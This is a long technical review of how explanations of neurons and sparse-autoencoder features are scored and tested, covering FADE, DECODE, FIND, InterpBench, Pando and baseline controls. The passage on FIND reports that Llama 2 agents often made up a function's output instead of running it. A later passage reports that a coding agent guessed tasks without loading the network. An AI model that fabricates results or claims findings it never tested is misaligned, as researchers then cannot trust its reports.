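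### Weak explainers and unsuitable languages

Sometimes an explainer has the evidence it needs but draws the wrong conclusion from it. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes an SAE feature whose existing explanation was third-person singular verbs. Texts written to match this explanation did not activate the feature. A new explainer, trained with feedback from the features' own activations, identified the trigger as the word "Hates" in film titles. Two texts written from that explanation activated the feature more strongly than any example on Neuronpedia. The feature could be described briefly, but the old explainer had generalised from "Hates" to a whole class of verbs. The strong activations show that the new explanation found a real trigger, though not that it covers everything the feature responds to.

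A capable explainer can also fail because the right words aren't available. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, labelled neurons in image classifiers with the best match from a fixed list of words. They could check the labels in the final layer of ResNet-50, because each neuron there stands for a class with a known name. The average similarity between label and class name, where 1 means the same, was 0.42 with a list of 3,000 words, 0.53 with 20,000 words, and 0.97 with the class names themselves. The neurons, images and matching method stayed the same, so the vocabulary caused most of the shortfall.

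Grammar matters as well as vocabulary. In their later work, Oikarinen and Weng replaced single words with weighted sums of concepts, such as $w_1 \times \text{dog} + w_2 \times \text{pet}$. The predicted activation on an image is

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\, P(c_i \mid x),$$

where $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ is present. For the last hidden layer of ResNet-50, the average correlation between predicted and true activations rose from 0.19 with the single words to 0.38 with the sums. In three other networks it also roughly doubled, and in a fifth it quadrupled, from 0.05 to 0.22. Not all of this improvement comes from the language. The sums can contain up to ten concepts, so they are longer, and they fit the whole range of activations, whereas the single words fit only the top 100 images.

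English has an almost unlimited vocabulary, but it is vague. One of the GPT-4 explanations that Huang and colleagues examined is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether question marks count. More than 30% of those explanations contain "related to". When the scorer interprets such a phrase differently from the explainer, the score falls even if the explainer correctly identified what the neuron responds to. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations.

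The single-word method also led to an early claim that some neurons have no explanation. *CLIP-Dissect* scores how well each label matches its neuron. Oikarinen and Weng looked for the lowest cutoff at which the labels scoring above it would average 0.75 in a human rating, and settled on 0.16. About 70% of the neurons in one network and 78% in another passed. Oikarinen and Weng called the rest "uninterpretable", arguing that nothing simple explains what those neurons do.

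But the labels below the cutoff still averaged 0.53 in the human rating, compared with 0.66 for all labels, so people accepted many of them. The cutoff of 0.16 separates better labels from worse ones, and a neuron below it may still have an explanation. The data support only the claim that no single word from a particular list matched the top images of those neurons very well. Two years later, the same researchers doubled the average correlation in one of the two networks by allowing sums of words.

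### Noisy scores

A low score can also be bad luck, since it depends partly on which examples the test happens to draw. To measure how much of a score belongs to the feature itself, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation,

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

The between-feature variance $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ reflects lasting differences among features. The within-feature variance $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ reflects how much the same feature's score moves when some part of the pipeline changes. The ICC is near 1 when features keep their relative scores and near 0 when they don't. Estimates can be slightly negative. The table gives results for SAEs on two language models, Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second.

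| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Explainer model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Simulation scores hardly change when somebody rewords the explanation, but they are nearly useless for telling features apart once the examples change. On Pythia-160M, the random draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, while the choice among three SAE designs accounted for less than 7%. Many papers use these scores to compare SAE designs.

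Some of the effect of changing the text is real, since a feature for computer code should score badly on Wikipedia. But simulation scores were just as unstable between two collections of general web text. Comparing the explanations doesn't reveal this instability, because they remain similar in meaning while their scores change.

Averages are much more stable. Across four collections of text, the mean detection score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.66 and 0.69. The study therefore doesn't undermine results about hundreds of features, though it is a good reason not to call one feature unexplainable after one test. An ICC is also low when features are about equally easy to explain, so these values don't show that every score is mostly noise. Scoring the same explanation again on several new draws is the obvious way to check a low score. If the score rises from 0.2 to 0.6, neither the explainer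 nor the language caused the original shortfall.

Averaging over draws doesn't help when a scorer responds to something other than the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports that rules that don't use the explanation at all can outperform language-model scorers.

### Effects on the output and badly chosen units

Most explanations describe the text that activates a unit, but the unit's effect on what the model writes may be simpler. For example, the reputation feature of Paulo and colleagues has an effect that is easy to describe even though its triggers are not, so its low detection score is a poor reason to call it indescribable.

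Conversely, an explanation can predict a neuron's activations even though the neuron has no matching effect on the model's output. Huang and colleagues tested for this by swapping activations between two prompts. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, giving it the value it has on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They ran such tests for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, using groups of neurons whose explanations mentioned the concept being tested.

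The groups of neurons chosen using explanations had about as much effect as randomly chosen neurons on every task except numbers. Groups chosen by how well their activations tracked the concept, without any explanation, did far better. In the first layer, the best 20% by that measure accounted for 80% of the effect. The network does use these concepts, but the explanations were poor at identifying which neurons were involved. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough, so the individual neuron may have been the wrong thing to explain.

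SAE features can be badly chosen too. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes two features of Gemma 2 9b. One activates on words that start with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state". The other activates only on "state". The pair has a very short description, "words that start with 'sta'", but describing the first feature alone requires an exception that makes no sense in terms of English. A single exception adds few bits to a description, but a feature with hundreds of them would look very complicated on its own and still be simple in combination with its neighbours. Tests of one feature at a time can't detect this, and the individual explanations of these two features were accurate.

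### FADE's four measures

A single score does not distinguish between these causes. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) instead use four measures, hoping that different problems will produce different patterns of scores.

*Clarity* tests whether the explanation is precise enough to produce text that activates the unit. A language model writes passages that fit the explanation, and the test compares their activations $A_c$ with the activations $A_n$ of ordinary text. Let $P(a_c > a_n)$ be the share of pairs, one from each group, in which the written passage activates the unit more strongly. Then

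$$\text{Clarity} = |2\,P(a_c > a_n) - 1|.$$

Clarity is 0.8 if the written passage wins in 90% of pairs, and 0 if it wins in half of them. The absolute value accounts for neurons that represent a concept by a low activation.

*Responsiveness* applies the same formula to natural text. The language model rates passages 0, 1 or 2 by how clearly they express the concept. The test discards the ambiguous 1s and compares activations on passages rated 2 with those on passages rated 0.

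*Purity* asks whether the strong activations are reserved for the concept. The passages are the same as for responsiveness, but the measure is average precision,

$$\text{Purity} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\, p_j.$$

The test computes it by going down the list of passages from the strongest activation to the weakest. At each position $j$, the precision $p_j$ is the share of the first $j$ passages that express the concept, and the recall $r_j$ is the share of all concept passages that are among those $j$.

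Purity and responsiveness can differ widely. Suppose ten of 500 passages express the concept, but the unit activates most strongly on ten unrelated passages, with the concept passages next. Each concept passage activates the unit more strongly than 480 of the 490 passages without the concept, so responsiveness is 0.96. But purity is only 0.33, because the ten unrelated passages rank first.

*Faithfulness* tests the effect on the output. The model continues 50 random passages several times, with the unit's activation set to different strengths, and a language model judges whether the concept appears in each continuation. If $R$ lists the share of continuations with the concept at each strength, and $R_0$ is the share with the unit switched off,

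$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{\max(\max(R) - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}.$$

If the concept appears in 2% of continuations with the unit off and in 20% at the best setting, faithfulness is 0.18. The measure can't detect a unit that suppresses a concept.

Puri and colleagues illustrate four problems with real features. The last row of the table follows from the definition of faithfulness.

| Problem | Example | Measures that fall |
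|---|---|---|
| The explanation isn't specific enough to write activating text | "belt", for a feature that responds to "under someone's belt" | Clarity |
| The unit responds to the named word and to many unrelated words | "each" | Clarity and purity |
| The unit has other roles that the explanation leaves out | A feature whose main concept the explanation captures | Purity |
| The explanation is much too broad | A feature with an overly general description | Responsiveness and purity |
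| The explanation fits the inputs, but the unit doesn't produce the concept | | Faithfulness |

These patterns help in deciding what to try next. If only clarity is low, for example, the explanation is probably close and needs narrowing. If purity is low, adding the missing topics would raise it, because FADE allows a unit to respond to several unrelated topics as long as the explanation names them all. But the score can't show whether the full list would have two topics or two hundred.

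The experiments show that explainers often produce explanations that score lower than they could. For SAE features of Gemma 2 2b, the existing explanations on Neuronpedia had an average clarity of 0.43 and purity of 0.60. Puri and colleagues' revised procedure reached 0.57 and 0.69 on the same SAE. The choice of explainer mattered even more. Explanations from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, had a clarity of 0.39 and a purity of 0.35, compared with 0.61 and 0.73 for those from GPT-4o. Because the SAE is the same, these differences are lower bounds on the average size of the first bracket.

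GPT-4o mini scored 0.58, close to GPT-4o's 0.70, and raising the number of examples from 5 to 50 increased clarity only from 0.56 to 0.60. These small differences may mean that the scores are approaching their ceiling, or that similar models reading similar examples miss the same things.

Whether an explanation describes a feature's input or its output affects which measures it scores badly on. One method in the comparison lists the ten words that a feature makes most likely. It had the highest faithfulness, at 0.29 compared with 0.21 for the revised procedure, but its clarity was only 0.38. Someone who used clarity alone would reject these descriptions, even though they might be preferable for controlling the model.

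Each of the four measures can be noisy. Van der Ben and colleagues tested purity and found that the random draw of examples accounted for 67% of its variance on one model and 62% on the other. A diagnosis based on one feature's pattern of scores should hold on a second draw of examples before anyone acts on it.

### DECODE and the "noisy" features

Kim and colleagues tried to attribute failures to their sources across an entire SAE. DECODE is an interactive system that helps researchers sort features into five categories:

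- *Incoherent splitting*: two features divide one concept without a clear boundary, as in the "sta" example.
- *Well-explained*: the explanations capture what the activating examples have in common.
- *Missed syntax*: the explanations leave out a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix.
- *Missed context*: the explanations leave out a shared topic, domain or tone.
- *Noisy activation*: the feature activates on mixed examples with no coherent pattern.

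Kim and colleagues attribute missed syntax and missed context to the explainer, and incoherent splitting and noisy activation to the SAE. If these categories are right, they nearly separate bad explanations from indescribable phenomena.

The team applied the system to 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma 2 9b. Each feature came with 20 examples that activated it to varying degrees, explanations from three language models, and three scores for each explanation. Three researchers with experience in interpretability each spent about two hours on the features. They gave 88, 85 and 106 features a final category by hand, and a classifier extended each researcher's judgments to the rest. The numbers in parentheses in the table show how many features each researcher put in that category by hand.

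| | Incoherent splitting | Well-explained | Missed syntax | Missed context | Noisy activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 57 (26) | 8,403 (41) | 70 (3) | 731 (2) | 7,123 (16) |
| Expert 2 | 18 (16) | 7,567 (40) | 1,187 (6) | 243 (3) | 7,369 (20) |
| Expert 3 | 42 (14) | 7,319 (61) | 820 (4) | 590 (2) | 7,613 (25) |

All three classify between 43% and 46% of the features as noisy activation, far more than they assign to the two explainer failures combined. Kim and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the SAE and that retraining it would help, while better prompts for the explainer would not.

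They also tested how well scores could do the same job without people, using a rule that assigned categories from fixed cutoffs. The rule identified only 10% of the noisy features and labeled 58% of them well-explained, whereas each expert identified between 67% and 87%. So a feature can have acceptable scores even though people see no pattern in its examples. But the rule was lenient. Its cutoff for a good explanation was an average score of 0.35, although guessing would score about 0.5 on these tests. A stricter rule might have caught more noisy features.

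The team compared overall performance using macro-F1. An F1 score combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages it over the five categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones. The rule scored 0.36, individual experts 0.37 to 0.41, pairs of experts 0.50 to 0.54, and all three experts together 0.62.

These scores were measured against a reference set with serious limits. It consists of the 233 features that at least one expert had labelled by hand. Claude Opus 4.8 and one of the paper's authors labelled them again without seeing the experts' answers, and the author then chose the final labels after reading the model's reasons. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these labels reflect the author's reading of the categories and are not independent ground truth. Only 16 of the features are cases of missed syntax and 11 of missed context, so a few labels can noticeably change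 the average.

The group's 0.62 also applies only to features that somebody looked at, because every feature in the reference set has a hand label from the group. When the team scored the two kinds of label separately, the experts' hand labels got 0.60 to 0.65, but the labels extended by the classifier got only 0.23 to 0.29. The classifier may do better elsewhere, since the reference set contains many difficult cases. Still, the classifier labeled nearly all of the 7,000 or so noisy features in each expert's total, and it learned the category from at most 25 examples.

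Even if all of these labels are correct, they mean only that a person looked at 20 examples and three explanations, usually for about a minute, and saw no pattern. The experts sometimes overlooked a pattern. Expert 2 read the suggested explanation "missing" for one feature, found few matches and marked the explanations as inadequate, but later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and changed the label to well-explained. This expert reversed two other labels in the same way. Expert 3 wanted to test whether a feature would activate on new text, but the system didn't allow it. Kim and colleagues suggest that features with several meanings, or features best described by their outputs, might deserve their own category. The reputation feature could easily have been labeled noisy.

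The experts found a pattern in about 55% of the features, but the share that actually have one depends on how many patterns the experts overlooked. If the experts never imagined a pattern that wasn't there and overlooked none, the other 45% have no pattern. If they still imagined none but overlooked one pattern in five, roughly 31% of the features have no pattern. If they overlooked 45% of patterns, every feature could have one and the experts would still have found patterns in only 55%. Nobody has measured how many patterns the experts overlook, and doing so would require features whose patterns are already known.

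## Testing explainers on functions with known descriptions

Researchers can find out how many patterns an explainer overlooks by testing it on patterns they wrote themselves. In a *known-answer test*, they construct a function that has a description of $\ell$ bits, withhold the description and ask the explainer to find it. Because the description predicts the function exactly, the attainable score $A(\ell)$ should be 1. If the explainer's description scores 0.2, the missing 0.8 comes from the explainer or the scorer. Researchers can separate the two by scoring the correct description. If it gets 0.6, the scorer accounts for 0.4 of the shortfall.

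The same test shows how strongly an explainer's failure on a real unit suggests that the unit has no short description. If the explainer recovers 95 of 100 planted functions with short descriptions, its failure on a real unit is a good reason to doubt that the unit has one. If it recovers only 30, we should expect it to fail on most units whether or not they have short descriptions. Neuroscientists have met this problem too. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of visual neurons in monkeys, points out that experiments usually show a neuron hundreds to thousands of images. Some neurons that looked uninterpretable proved clearly selective when tested with more varied images.

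### Neuron puzzles and FIND

Bills and colleagues (2023) included a small test on artificial neurons with known descriptions, which they called "neuron puzzles", and had a person attempt the puzzles for comparison. There were only 19, according to *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023). If an explainer solved about half of them, the standard error of its success rate would be 11 percentage points, so 19 puzzles are hardly enough to distinguish a mediocre explainer from a fairly good one.

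FIND contains more than 2,000 functions. The explainer can run each function on inputs of its choice but can't look inside. One thousand of the functions are numeric, such as $ax + b$ or $|x|$. Some of these add random noise, combine two simpler functions, or return meaningless values over part of their range. Another 1,000 functions change strings of letters, for example by reversing them, and 70% of these functions chain two operations.

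The functions in FIND most like the units of a language model take a word and return a number between 0 and 1 for how closely it relates to a concept, such as "plants and botany". There are 140 of these, and 60 more that respond to either of two concepts. Another group maps one thing to a related fact about it, such as a country to its capital, and some of these functions have an exception, such as "undefined for countries in Asia".

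Schwettmann and colleagues scored the explanations in two ways. For numeric and string functions, the explainer had to write code. A numeric function $f$ counted as recovered if the explainer's version $g$ had a normalised error

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(f(x)-g(x))^2]}{\mathbb{E}[f(x)^2]} < 0.1,$$

while code for a string function had to give the exact output on test strings. For explanations in English, a second language model read the explanation and chose which of three examples fitted it, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

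The table shows the success rates of GPT-4, the strongest of the four models, when it ran its own experiments, read ten ready-made examples, or did both.

| Functions | Scored by | Own experiments | Examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | Code | 33% | | |
| Strings | Code | 23% | | |
| Strings | Choice of three | 82% | | |
| Concepts | Choice of three | 56% | 89% | 89% |
| Facts | Choice of three | 78% | 74% | 92% |

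When GPT-4 ran its own experiments, it failed to adequately describe 48% of the functions overall. The Llama 2 models, also running their own experiments, did no better than guessing on strings and concepts, and they often made up a function's output instead of running it. These results are from 2023 models and are weak evidence about current ones, but how GPT-4 failed is still worth knowing.

The first was a narrow search. The models tended to begin with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function for arachnids or *The New York Times*. When two of the ten starting examples were related to the concept, GPT-4's success rate on these functions, which can be described in a few words, rose from 56% to 89%.

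GPT-4 also misread good data. One numeric function drops from 9.7 to 0.7 around $x = 5.7$. GPT-4 ran it on every whole number from −50 to 50 and got 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7, but then wrote that the drop happens between −6 and 0.

Descriptions also often left out small exceptions, which the scoring penalized only lightly. For a country-to-capital function with an exception, only two of the ten test questions concerned the exception, so a description that omitted it could still get eight right. The choice of test also made a large difference for the string functions, where GPT-4 recovered 23% under one test and 82% under the other.

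### Checking the score with damaged explanations

A recovery rate is only as reliable as the score used to compute it. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 scores by introducing errors into a correct explanation and checking whether the score went down. They represented an explanation as a list of labels $c$, with a 1 for each input that contains the concept and a 0 for each that doesn't.

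The *missing labels* test changes each label of 1 to 0 with probability one half, which makes the explanation too specific. The *extra labels* test changes random 0s to 1s until the number of 1s roughly doubles, which makes it too broad. A score passes if it falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of the units in each test. The tests cover real neurons in vision and language models and idealised neurons that match a concept perfectly.

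Only five scores passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve).

| Score | Falls when labels are missing | Falls when labels are added |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation on all the data | 99.4% of units | 99.9% |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
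| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |

Most of the failures come from units that fire rarely. Suppose a unit fires on one token in 1,000, and an overly broad explanation predicts that it fires on that token and one other. The explanation's accuracy is 99.9%, almost the same as a perfect explanation's, but the correlation drops from 1 to about 0.71 and the IoU from 1 to 0.5.

Top-and-random scoring fails the extra labels test because its few random excerpts rarely contain the inputs on which a broad explanation is wrong, as in the "year 2000 and 2001" example.

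Oikarinen and colleagues also used neurons whose correct labels they knew, such as those in the final layer of a classifier. They paired every neuron with every candidate explanation and measured how consistently each score ranked the correct pairs above the incorrect ones. A perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one gets close to 0. Correlation on all the data scored highest, at 0.88, compared with 0.66 for the top-and-random version.

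*CoSy* (2024) needs no labels because it generates its own images. Given the explanation "polka dots", an image generator produces pictures of polka dots, and the test compares the neuron's activations on these pictures and on ordinary photographs. *LINE* (2026), which describes a newer explainer for image models, lists two versions of the comparison. One measures how well the neuron's activation separates the two groups of images, and the other measures the difference in activation between them.

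Both comparisons fail the missing labels test. A neuron that responds to any cat activates strongly on generated pictures of black cats, so the explanation "black cats" gets an excellent score. The same happens if a neuron responds to cats, cars and staircases and the explanation mentions only cats. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that any score based only on generated data has this weakness, because the labels come from the prompt, which doesn't cover the neuron's other triggers. FADE's clarity measure has the same weakness, which its purity measure helps compensate for.

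### Networks that contain a known algorithm

FIND's functions are mostly short programs, whereas interpretability researchers study parts of networks. Tracr narrows this gap by compiling programs written in a small language called RASP into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Researchers then know exactly what each part does. But the compiled weights look quite unlike those that training produces.

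*InterpBench* (2024) therefore trains new transformers to work the way the compiled ones do. The training swaps a component's activations between two inputs and rewards the network if its output changes as the program implies it should. It also penalises any effect from components that the program doesn't use. InterpBench has 85 such networks, plus one with a simplified version of an algorithm found in GPT-2. On held-out data, all of them scored 100% on both requirements.

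*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses 84 of these networks to test agents, which are language models that can write and run code. The networks perform small tasks such as sorting, counting and computing what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Together they have 163 components, each with a known role. The agent is given the components that matter and has to explain what they do.

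For each component, the agent inspects the activations, proposes a hypothesis and tests it by changing the activations. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries again, up to three times. It then gives each component one of five role tags and a short description, and infers what task the whole network performs. Two language models score the descriptions, and the lower score counts.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
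|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of descriptions, from 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task descriptions | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

Accuracy on the role tags overstates the agents' ability. Of the 163 components, 72 have the tag "mapper", so an agent that always answered "mapper" would be right 44% of the time. The descriptions are a harder test, and even the best average score was 0.59.

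Many of the failures had little to do with how hard the components were to describe. In a sample of 17 components, the three strongest models nearly always formed hypotheses that followed from their observations. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but almost half of its code crashed, often because of programming mistakes such as giving an array the wrong shape. A researcher who saw only the final explanations could easily conclude that a component was complicated when the model's code had simply crashed.

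Agents can also get the right answer without good evidence for it. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without their step-by-step procedure. It identified the task as often as their own agent did, 77% of the time. But it changed activations to test its explanation in only 15 of the 31 cases, and in four it guessed the task from the example inputs and outputs without ever loading the network.

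Published findings about real networks are imperfect as known answers, though using them avoids the need for artificial networks. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 six published analyses to reproduce. The agent did fairly well, but the underlying model showed signs of having memorised at least one analysis and could guess others from superficial cues. Some of the published answers were also doubtful. One component described as a "previous-token head" put most of its attention on the previous token in only 42% of cases.

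The agent in that study designed its own experiments and made an average of 14 tool calls per component, but it was no more accurate overall than the same model reading a fixed set of results in one pass.

### Agents on real features

Haklay and colleagues credit Rott Shaham and colleagues with showing that agents can design interpretability experiments and revise their hypotheses much as people do. The agent in that work, MAIA, studies image models. Oikarinen and colleagues classify MAIA's evaluation as a variant of the difference in average activation on generated images. An explanation that covers only part of a neuron's behaviour could therefore score well.

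*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to SAE features in three language models. It starts with ten texts that strongly activate a feature and proposes four explanations. It writes new text to test each one, measures the activation, then accepts, rejects or revises the explanation. If it accepts several explanations, the final description can include them all.

Neuronpedia described one feature as negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the explanation to "can't". Across ten features from each of four layers per model, SAGE's explanations were better for generating text that activated the feature. The largest gain was from 0.12 to 0.67, in layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20b. Predictions of activation on existing text improved less. Both methods used GPT-5, so the gain came from the extra experiments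 and revisions. Many of the earlier explanations could therefore have been better.

But in layer 11 of Qwen3-4b, SAGE raised the first measure only from 0.12 to 0.23. The features have no known correct descriptions, so the experiment can't measure how often SAGE misses a description that exists.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) reverses the task by giving an agent a concept and having it find the matching SAE feature. The agent searches by writing its own test texts, up to 64 per request. The benchmark compares the agent's choice with a feature selected by an expert. This measures how well an agent searches, but a good result wouldn't show that the agent could describe an unfamiliar feature.

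### The recovery curve

An overall success rate mixes easy functions with hard ones. A more useful measure is the *recovery curve*, which gives a separate success rate for each length of description:

$$R(\ell) = \frac{\text{planted functions of length } \ell \text{ that the explainer recovers}}{\text{all planted functions of length } \ell}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the length in bits of the description the researchers planted, and a function counts as recovered if its explanation scores above a fixed threshold on fresh data. The numbers below are invented to show what such a curve might look like.

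| Length of planted description | Recovered (illustrative) | |
|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | 95% | ███████████████████ |
| 100 bits | 90% | ██████████████████ |
| 300 bits | 70% | ██████████████ |
| 1,000 bits | 25% | █████ |
| 3,000 bits | 5% | █ |

If this explainer fails on a real unit, the unit probably doesn't have a 100-bit description, although the strength of that conclusion also depends on how common such descriptions are among real units. The failure is almost no evidence against a 1,000-bit description, since the explainer would usually have missed one. Estimating a curve like this also requires a fair number of functions at each length. With 40 functions per length, the standard error of the 70% figure would be about seven percentage points.

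The length of the planted description is only an upper limit on the length of the function's shortest description. A rule with many clauses might be equivalent to a much simpler one that its author didn't notice, so researchers should look for simpler versions before they record the length.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) provide something close to a measured curve. They trained copies of Gemma 2 2b, a small language model, to answer yes-or-no questions such as whether to buy a car, given ten facts about it. Each copy learned a random decision tree that depended on one to four of the facts. GPT-5.1 wrote a rule based on each copy's answers to ten random inputs, and GPT-4.1 used the rule to predict that copy's answers to other inputs.

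The second column of the table gives a rough count of the bits needed to choose the facts and the answer at each end point of the tree, assuming that about half the end points have the answer yes. The count leaves out numerical thresholds. The other columns give the prediction accuracy for models not trained to explain themselves.

| Facts in the rule | Rough length | GPT-5.1 with ten answers | With relevance patching added | Tree search |
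|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 bits | 94.4% | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 8 bits | 83.9% | 90.4% | 86.6% |
| 3 | 13 bits | 64.5% | 70.9% | 66.2% |
| 4 | 23 bits | 57.2% | 60.8% | 58.2% |

*Relevance patching* uses the model's internals to estimate how much each fact contributed to the answer. The tree search is a simple program that samples decision trees consistent with the ten answers and takes a vote among them. Up to 60% of the answers can be the same, so an accuracy below about 60% may be no better than always giving the more common answer.

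Accuracy falls sharply between two and three facts, where the rule also becomes longer than ten bits. Ten yes-or-no answers carry at most ten bits, so they can't generally identify a longer rule. The tree search does little better than GPT-5.1 there, even though the rule is a tree and the search considers only trees. Most of the drop therefore comes from having too few examples, and accuracy improves with more. A recovery curve has to use the same number and kind of examples that the explainer gets for real units.

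### Are planted functions like learned ones?

The main objection to all these tests is that the functions people plant may be unlike the ones networks learn. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are smaller, tidier and more algorithmic than many mechanisms in ordinary language models. Responding to a similar concern, Zhong and colleagues argue that negative results are still informative, because methods that struggle in a simple setting are unlikely to succeed in a harder one.

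That reply is fair if the question is whether explainers are good enough, but it helps less in deciding whether a real unit is indescribable. If planted functions are easier to describe than real ones, the recovery rate overstates how well explainers do on real units, and a failure on a real unit looks like stronger evidence of indescribability than it is. The bias could also go the other way, because a random decision tree follows no logic that an explainer could guess, whereas a unit trained on human text may well track something that a language model can name.

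There is a little direct evidence on how well the results carry over to ordinary trained models. Khan and colleagues also ran their agent on ten components that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight correctly and GPT-5.4 described six. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions on the artificial networks, got one right and seven wrong. It often inferred that a component caused the answer because the component's activity was correlated with the answer. Ten components are too few for a reliable ranking, but a gap this large is a good reason to check before assuming that a recovery rate from one kind of network applies to another.

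Pando answers part of the objection by planting functions in trained networks. Each function is spread through the weights of a model that also learned from ordinary text, and the explainer has to deal with everything else the model represents. In Pando, SAE features and circuit tracing, two popular ways of looking inside a model, gave no reliable improvement over using the ten answers alone.

Researchers can also make planted functions fire as rarely as real units do. An agent that tries 50 random words on a concept covering one word in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of hitting it. If the planted concepts are much more common than that, the test will overestimate what the agent can find. The agent should also start from the same kind of evidence for planted functions as for real units, since two relevant examples made a large difference to GPT-4 in FIND.

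Planted functions leave out one kind of unit, even when the firing rate and the evidence are matched. Someone has to write down a planted function, so it always has a description in a language its author knows. A unit that tracks a concept nobody has named can't be planted this way, and an explainer could recover every function in FIND and still fail to describe such a unit.

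## Scores of random directions, untrained networks and empty rules

Suppose the explanation of an SAE feature gets a fuzzing score of 0.8, where guessing would get about 0.5. If features of an untrained network also average 0.8, the score is no evidence that training produced anything. And if a rule that doesn't use the explanation gets 0.8 on the same passages, the score isn't evidence about the explanation either.

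Known-answer tests indicate how high a score can go when a good description exists. A *baseline* gives the low end of the scale, which is needed to interpret low scores as well as high ones. A simulation score of 0.15 is worthless if random directions score the same, but if they score 0.01, the explanation has captured something real.

| Baseline | What it removes | If it scores as well as the real thing |
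|---|---|---|
| Random direction | The choice of unit | The unit is no easier to describe than an arbitrary mixture |
| Token-lookup table | All context | The score doesn't show that the explanation captures context |
| Untrained network | Everything the network learned | The score doesn't show that training produced the unit |
| SAE with random parts | Part of what the SAE learned | The score doesn't depend on learning that part |
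| Rule that ignores the explanation | The explanation | The score is no evidence about the explanation |

### Random directions

To make a random direction, researchers usually draw each weight from a normal distribution and rescale the vector to length 1. Bolukbasi and colleagues included such directions as a control in their study of BERT's neurons. They showed people the sentences with the strongest activations and asked whether they saw a pattern. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that people found one in 80% of the sets from 25 single coordinates, 82% of the sets from 33 random directions, and 14% of 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences. The difference between 80% and 82% is not meaningful with samples this small.

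A random direction in a trained network still carries meaning. BERT tends to place similar sentences close together, so the sentences that score highest along almost any direction resemble each other. The patterns were probably real, but finding one along a coordinate was not evidence that BERT uses that coordinate.

The 14% is useful in its own right, because it estimates how often people see a pattern where there is none. The estimate that 31% of the SAE features in the DECODE study have no pattern assumed that the experts overlooked one pattern in five but imagined none. If they also imagined a pattern in 14% of the features without one, the figure rises to about 38%. (The two tasks differ, so this is only a rough guide.)

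Early tests of SAEs in 2023, on the smallest Pythia model, also used random directions. In one layer of neurons, SAE features got higher simulation scores than random directions or single neurons. In the *residual stream*, the running total that every layer of a transformer adds to, SAE features scored higher than single coordinates on both strong and random excerpts when each kind was scored separately. On a combined score they seemed no better, but some coordinates stay high through a whole excerpt, so an explanation such as "numeric values" can raise that score by separating strong excerpts from random ones, without predicting anything inside them.

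Many researchers would object that random directions are too easy to beat. A few directions carry most of the variation in a network's activations, and a direction with independent random weights mostly misses them. *SteerCheck* (2026) points out that such random directions preserve only scale. A unit could therefore outscore them just by pointing where activations vary most.

A stronger comparison draws each direction $v$ from a normal distribution with the same covariance $\hat\Sigma$ as the activations:

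$$v \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \hat\Sigma).$$

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) combines this control with another that shuffles the labels and repeats the whole fitting procedure. If covariance-matched directions do as well as the real one, the real one is no better than a typical direction. If the shuffled version does as well, the fitting procedure alone can produce the result.

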